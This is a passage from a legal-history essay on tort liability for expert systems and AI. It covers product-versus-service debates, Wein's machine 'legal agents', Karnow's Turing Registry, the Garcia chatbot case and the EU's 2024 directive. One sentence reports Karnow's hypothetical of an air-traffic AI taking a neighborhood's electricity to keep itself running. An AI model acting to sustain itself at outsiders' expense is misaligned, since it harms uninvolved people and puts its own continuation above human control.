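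Mortimer also argued, less convincingly, that if the program had no defect, the only reasonable conclusion would be that the doctor had been negligent. This does not follow, because a sound program and a careful doctor can both miss a rare disease.

Mortimer classed the national computer network for matching organ donors with patients as a service, because hospitals paid fees to use it, did not own it and depended on a constant flow of new data. By this reasoning, a company could move a diagnostic program from diskettes to a central computer and improve its chances of avoiding strict liability for the same wrong answer. On policy grounds, Mortimer argued that strict liability would discourage other companies from building such networks, and also noted the more general objection that it would favor large companies able to insure themselves.

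### Duties for developers and specialists

The *Computer/Law Journal* had also published Turley's *Expert Software Systems* (1988), on the programs' legal implications, shortly before Mortimer's note. Articles for other readerships followed, including Cannataci's *Law, liability and expert systems* (1989), which considered the liability of sellers, users and contributors. Cannataci suggested that legislators might restrict lawsuits to avoid discouraging people from creating the systems. That would have protected developers without requiring courts to classify software.

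Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems*, warned businesses that knowledge engineers, specialists and users could all face legal scrutiny. According to Kingston, they drew on two cases in which hospitals were liable for choosing physicians not competent for the care required. By analogy, a developer that asks a general practitioner to write rules for heart surgery may be negligent before any programming begins.

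Mykytyn and colleagues recommended using licensed experts and suggested licensing the systems themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had already required a program that recommended stocks to register as a financial adviser. Under these proposals, a licensing body's standards could be used to judge the developer's conduct.

Gerstner (1993), in *Liability Issues with Artificial Intelligence Software*, leaned towards treating software as a product, partly, by Kingston's account, because a court had found electricity to be one. The comparison answers the objection that software is intangible, but electricity does not give advice, so it leaves open the harder question of whether software that does is a product. Gerstner also argued that a negligence claim over an expert system should measure the vendor against an expert, or at least a professional. Most courts that had considered computer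 malpractice had refused to go that far. Gerstner's examples of possible negligence included failing to keep the program's knowledge up to date, so a vendor could later become liable for a program that was sound when sold.

### Wein's machines with duties

While the other writers looked for a responsible person, Wein argued that some "unattended" machines, those that do a job without a human operator, could have legal duties of their own. These "legal agents", as Wein called them, would have duties but no rights, whereas a corporation has both.

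As evidence, Wein noted that courts already reached different results when machines replaced people. In *Ellish v. Airport Parking Co. of America* (1973), a machine at the entrance to a parking lot apparently gave a ticket to a thief on foot. The thief used it to drive Ms. Ellish's car out past the attendants at the exit. Courts usually held that staffed lots had taken charge of customers' cars and had to look after them. In an automated lot, the customer was usually just renting a space, and Ellish lost.

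These cases show that the company's duty shrank when it installed a machine, not that the machine had a duty. The dissenting judge objected to that reduction. A court could correct it by applying the same duty to both kinds of parking lot, without giving the machine any legal status.

Wein's medical example is stronger. In a 1991 study, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) identified 97.2% of heart attacks among emergency patients, while physicians identified 77.7%. The network was also better at recognizing patients who were not having a heart attack. At those rates, physicians would miss 223 of every 1,000 heart attacks and the network would miss 28. But a physician might have caught some of those 28.

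A hospital that adopts the better method has probably acted reasonably, and so have the designers. Yet the network's decision about one patient may be a mistake that would count as negligence if a doctor made it. Wein concluded that people should be able to sue the machine directly.

A patient who sued the machine would have trouble collecting any money. Wein suggested that an intelligent machine might count as an independent contractor, whose employer is usually not liable for its negligence. The hospital would then escape liability, and the patient would get nothing, because the machine has no savings or insurance, as a human contractor might. Elsewhere Wein compared automated machines to slaves. In early Roman law, the owner of a slave who caused harm surrendered the slave to the victim, and only later could the owner pay compensation instead. That comparison points to the opposite result,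 with the hospital liable as the machine's owner. Wein's proposal needs an insurance fund or a liable owner to compensate anyone, and with either in place, it is not clear what suing the machine would add.

### Where the writers disagreed

The table compares the positions in Frank's 1988 version, Cole's message and Kingston's summary of the 1990 article, the passages of Gemignani that Mortimer and Zoppini cite, and the articles by Mortimer and Wein.

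| Writer | Product or service | Liability standard | Effect of human judgement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Custom work is a service; later copies may be products | Negligence for services, strict liability for products | Usually breaks the link to the developer | Mostly the professional, until programs act more independently |
| Cole | Mainly a service | Negligence, with a possible exception for life-threatening uses | The user may have caused the loss, but developers must allow for input errors | Potentially everyone involved, including specialists |
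| Gemignani | The case for strict liability implies a product | Strict liability, perhaps limited by disclaimers | Relying on people may be negligent in some tasks | The manufacturer, which passes the cost to users |
| Mortimer | Product if mass-produced, service if custom-made or networked | Strict liability for manufacturing defects, otherwise negligence | A doctor's misuse is negligence, but the maker may still be liable for a defect | The manufacturer, the doctor or both |
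| Wein | Some machines are legal agents | The machine's decision may be negligent even if its designers were careful | Absent when the machine is unattended | Unclear: the owner or the machine |

Some of the differences come from the writers' examples. Frank gave human judgement so much weight because his patients dealt with a doctor rather than directly with the program. Joe had no such adviser, and in Gemignani's aircraft example there was no time to consult one. Frank also expected developers to face more liability when people relied on programs directly, so these examples don't show that the writers disagreed.

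Frank was more willing than Cole to call packaged programs products. This would have made no practical difference to Joe, because his loss was purely financial, but it would have mattered to someone who was physically injured after following a home-diagnosis program.

Frank and Mortimer differ on who is liable if a typing error in a packaged program leads a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. Under Frank's licensing argument, the doctor is responsible, while Mortimer's rule lets the patient recover from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Mortimer was not entirely consistent, having accepted that a doctor's judgement might break the causal chain in the case of COMET, the program on medical consent. But Mortimer's general rule gives the patient a second defendant, which matters if the doctor acted reasonably and owes the patient nothing.

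## Who cited Frank, and how the law has answered since

Citation counts for Frank's 1987 article and the 1988 version are not readily available, so the best evidence of who cited them is in the footnotes of later work. Wein's 1992 article, Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) and Weston Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017) all deal with liability for AI. None of their 480 combined footnotes cites either version of Frank's work, or anything by Cole or Gemignani.

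A sample of three articles is too small to show that lawyers ignored Frank. It leaves out Cole's long article of 1990, Gemignani's of 1991 and Gerstner's of 1993, which covered much of the same ground and are more likely to contain early citations.

Wein's omission of Frank is the most surprising, because Wein cites another article from *AI Magazine*, Marshal Willick's 1983 piece on whether the law might one day treat machines as persons. An article by Frank appeared in the same magazine five years later. Wein probably did not cite it because Wein wanted to know whether a machine could have duties of its own, while Frank assumed that a person or a company would pay. Wein relied more on philosophers, such as James Moor, who argued that computers do make decisions but are not legally responsible for them.

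Karnow and Kowert had less reason to cite Frank. Karnow thought expert systems posed no serious legal difficulty and soon moved on to other software. Kowert relied mainly on general tort cases, and the oldest work on AI liability in Kowert's footnotes dates from 2009.

Citations of Cole and Gemignani are easier to trace than citations of Frank. Mortimer and Zoppini both quoted Gemignani in 1989, and Kingston was still using Cole's 1990 article in 2018 to explain what developers might owe to users. But these citations are too few to show that either writer had more readers than Frank.

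The field is older than some later scholars have made it sound. Frank considered what a doctor would have to prove against a developer, and Cole discussed a careful developer's duties in 1990. Yet Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, wrote that scholarship on AI and tort law had mostly set negligence aside, and named two notable exceptions, both from 2017, one of them Kowert's article.

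Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey go further in "Untangling AI Liability", which they describe as the first full consideration of tort law's role in harms from AI. Cole's earlier article covered that subject in a hundred pages, using the term "expert systems". Their description is easier to defend if "AI" means programs that learn from data, which writers in the 1980s mostly did not discuss.

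### Karnow's objection

Karnow, a San Francisco lawyer, thought courts could handle expert systems because each had a known purpose and worked on carefully prepared data. A court could trace harm to the program, to the people who wrote or trained it, or to a user who had misused it, for example by applying a program for diagnosing car engines to a sick person.

This leaves out the questions that Frank found hard. A court that traces a wrong diagnosis to a program must still decide whether the program was defective and whether the doctor's judgement broke the causal link. Karnow's objection to the methods of the 1980s is more serious for the software expected to come next.

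Karnow predicted that programs called intelligent agents would gather information and act on it without instructions. For example, an agent might detect that its user had been phoning people in Los Angeles and had a trip planned for Friday, then book a flight. Agents would move between computers, change as they ran and work with agents their makers had never seen.

They would also make occasional disastrous decisions, because a program that can find an unexpected solution can also find a bad one. Testing could not rule this out. Karnow gives the example of a program with only 20 commands, which can run in any order. There are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten commands, and testing them all at one second each would take some 300,000 years.

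Karnow's main example is Alef, an imaginary system for controlling air traffic. Its agents run on aircraft, in control towers and on satellites, and their makers include aircraft manufacturers, pilots and Alef itself. In one hypothetical accident, Alef detects a plane's sudden loss of height and attributes it to a fuel problem, when the plane has just avoided a collision. Alef then sends another plane into the same airspace, and the two collide.

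The victims' families would have to prove cause in fact, which usually means that the accident would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. They would also have to prove proximate cause, the legal name for the policy choice among causes that Frank had described. Proximate cause depends mostly on what the defendant should have foreseen.

Karnow argued that the test of proximate cause would fail for two reasons. Nobody could have foreseen Alef's particular mistake, so courts should treat it as a superseding cause, like an unexpected storm. A judge also could not single out one program as responsible, because the mistake came from the interaction of many programs, some of which might since have changed or disappeared.

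Frank had assumed that courts would have identifiable people to choose between, so he and Karnow made opposite predictions about programs that act without human oversight. Frank expected more liability for the people behind them, since no human judgement would break the causal chain, whereas Karnow expected less because the program's own judgement would break it.

Karnow's solution was a "Turing Registry", which would work as follows:

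1. A developer submits an agent to the registry, which estimates the risk and charges a premium. More intelligent agents cost more, because they are less predictable.
2. The registry adds an encrypted certificate to the agent. Airlines, hotels and other operators admit only certified agents to their systems.
3. If a certified agent is a cause in fact of some damage, the registry pays, without asking about fault or proximate cause.

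Ordinary liability insurance pays only after someone establishes that the insured person is liable, so it would not help if courts could no longer determine liability. The registry would spread losses through premiums, much as Gemignani wanted strict liability to spread them through prices. The philosopher John Snapper had proposed something similar in 1985. According to Wein, Snapper wanted the law to require no-fault insurance for computers that do sensitive work such as medical care.

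Karnow acknowledged that people outside the network might not be compensated, for instance if Alef took electricity from a neighborhood to keep itself running. Agents that kept changing would also be hard to recognize, so Karnow suggested certifying the messages between them.

The registry also exposes a weakness in Karnow's argument about foreseeability. Setting a premium requires an estimate of how likely an agent is to cause serious harm, and a developer could make the same estimate. A collision is the obvious danger of a faulty air traffic system, even though nobody can predict which planes will collide.

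Courts often do not require a defendant to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. Kowert discusses *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), in which a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. New York's highest court held that the contractor accused of failing to secure the site did not have to foresee that exact sequence of events.

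Karnow's point about singling out one program is harder to answer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two people fired guns and one hit the plaintiff, but nobody knew which. The California court held both liable unless one could prove his innocence. Karnow replied that courts seldom shift the burden of proof this way, and cited a later case in which a court refused to do so for a large group of asbestos manufacturers. The objection therefore has some force against a network of agents from hundreds of sources, but little against a diagnostic program supplied by one company, the kind of case Frank had in mind.

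### Whether software is now a product

American courts have not settled whether software is a product in tort law. A federal trial court in Florida considered the question for an AI chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case.

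The court let the product liability claims go ahead. It treated the app as a product where the claims concerned design defects, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The court reached the outcome Frank would have predicted for software sold in the same form to many consumers, but it looked at which aspect of the app had allegedly caused the harm, while Frank looked at how closely the supplier worked with the customer. Under the court's approach, a diagnostic program that lets a doctor enter an impossible weight has a design defect. A wrong diagnosis is harder to classify, because it might count as an idea, like the recipe in the Florida cookbook case.

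Even if a court decides that an AI program is a service, a malpractice claim against its programmers will probably fail. Nearly all such claims had failed when Tobey wrote *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018). Tobey points out that AI is quickly replacing professionals who are liable for malpractice, which makes it harder to justify treating programmers differently.

The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether customers receive it on a device or use it over a network. In Europe, a company will therefore gain little by moving a diagnostic program to a central computer, which on Mortimer's reasoning could have turned it into a service. The definition also doesn't depend on how much help the supplier gives, so Frank's patients at the first and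 tenth hospitals would have the same kind of claim.

Two of the old limits remain. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss, so Cole's investor would still need a different claim. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so wrong answers may lead to arguments like those left open in *Garcia*.

### Whether a doctor's judgement still protects the developer

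Frank expected a doctor's judgement to protect the developer from liability in most medical cases. Kowert explains that American courts once found such all-or-nothing results attractive because, under the older rules, they generally could not divide a loss between the people who had caused it. If one defendant had made a small mistake and somebody else had later done something much worse, a court could call the later act a superseding cause and so spare the first defendant from paying for everything.

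Most states now let juries assign each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose a jury awards Frank's patient $300,000 and finds the doctor 70% at fault and the developer 30%. In some states, the developer owes $90,000. In states that have kept joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $300,000 from the developer, which then has to recover $210,000 from the doctor. Kowert warned that this could ruin AI companies when the other party has no money, though a doctor would usually have malpractice insurance.

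Kowert cites a 1996 Supreme Court opinion which found that at least 44 of the 46 states with comparative fault still recognized superseding cause. But most courts now treat it as an ordinary question of foreseeability, so Frank's licensing argument would be a weak defense today unless the doctor had done something quite unexpected.

Kowert also thought negligence would be easier to prove than Frank did. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If an error in a program injures one patient in 10,000 and each injury costs $300,000, the expected harm is $30 per patient, or $3 million for 100,000 patients. After an accident, an expert witness can often point to a few lines of code that would have prevented it, and a jury may think typing them would have cost almost nothing.

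That comparison leaves out the cost of finding the error. Kowert also noted that when software has learned its behavior from examples, adding code may not be enough to correct it. The numbers the formula requires are also rarely available. Wein quotes Learned Hand, the judge who devised it, admitting two years later that the cost of care was the only part anyone could ever estimate.

The European directive gives developers less protection than American law. If a defect in a product helped cause an injury, another person's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A patient hurt by both a defective program and a careless doctor can claim the whole loss from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the doctor under national law. The patient still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but courts can presume either one if technical complexity makes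 it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows it is likely.

Selbst largely agrees with Frank on the doctor's own liability. Selbst argued that doctors who use AI to help choose a treatment should remain subject to malpractice law, and objected to letting professionals "disclaim their duties of care by buying a fancier computer."

But Selbst doubted this would be enough to compensate patients. A doctor using MYCIN could ask to see its reasoning and disagree with a rule. Many newer programs find patterns that people cannot recognize, so a doctor may be unable to tell a mistake from a correct answer that no human would have reached. A doctor who follows such a program may have acted reasonably and owe the patient nothing. If the developer were also protected, as Frank expected, the patient would receive no compensation. Selbst thought legislation would at least have to require AI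 whose workings users could understand, and that other kinds of regulation might do more to prevent uncompensated injuries.
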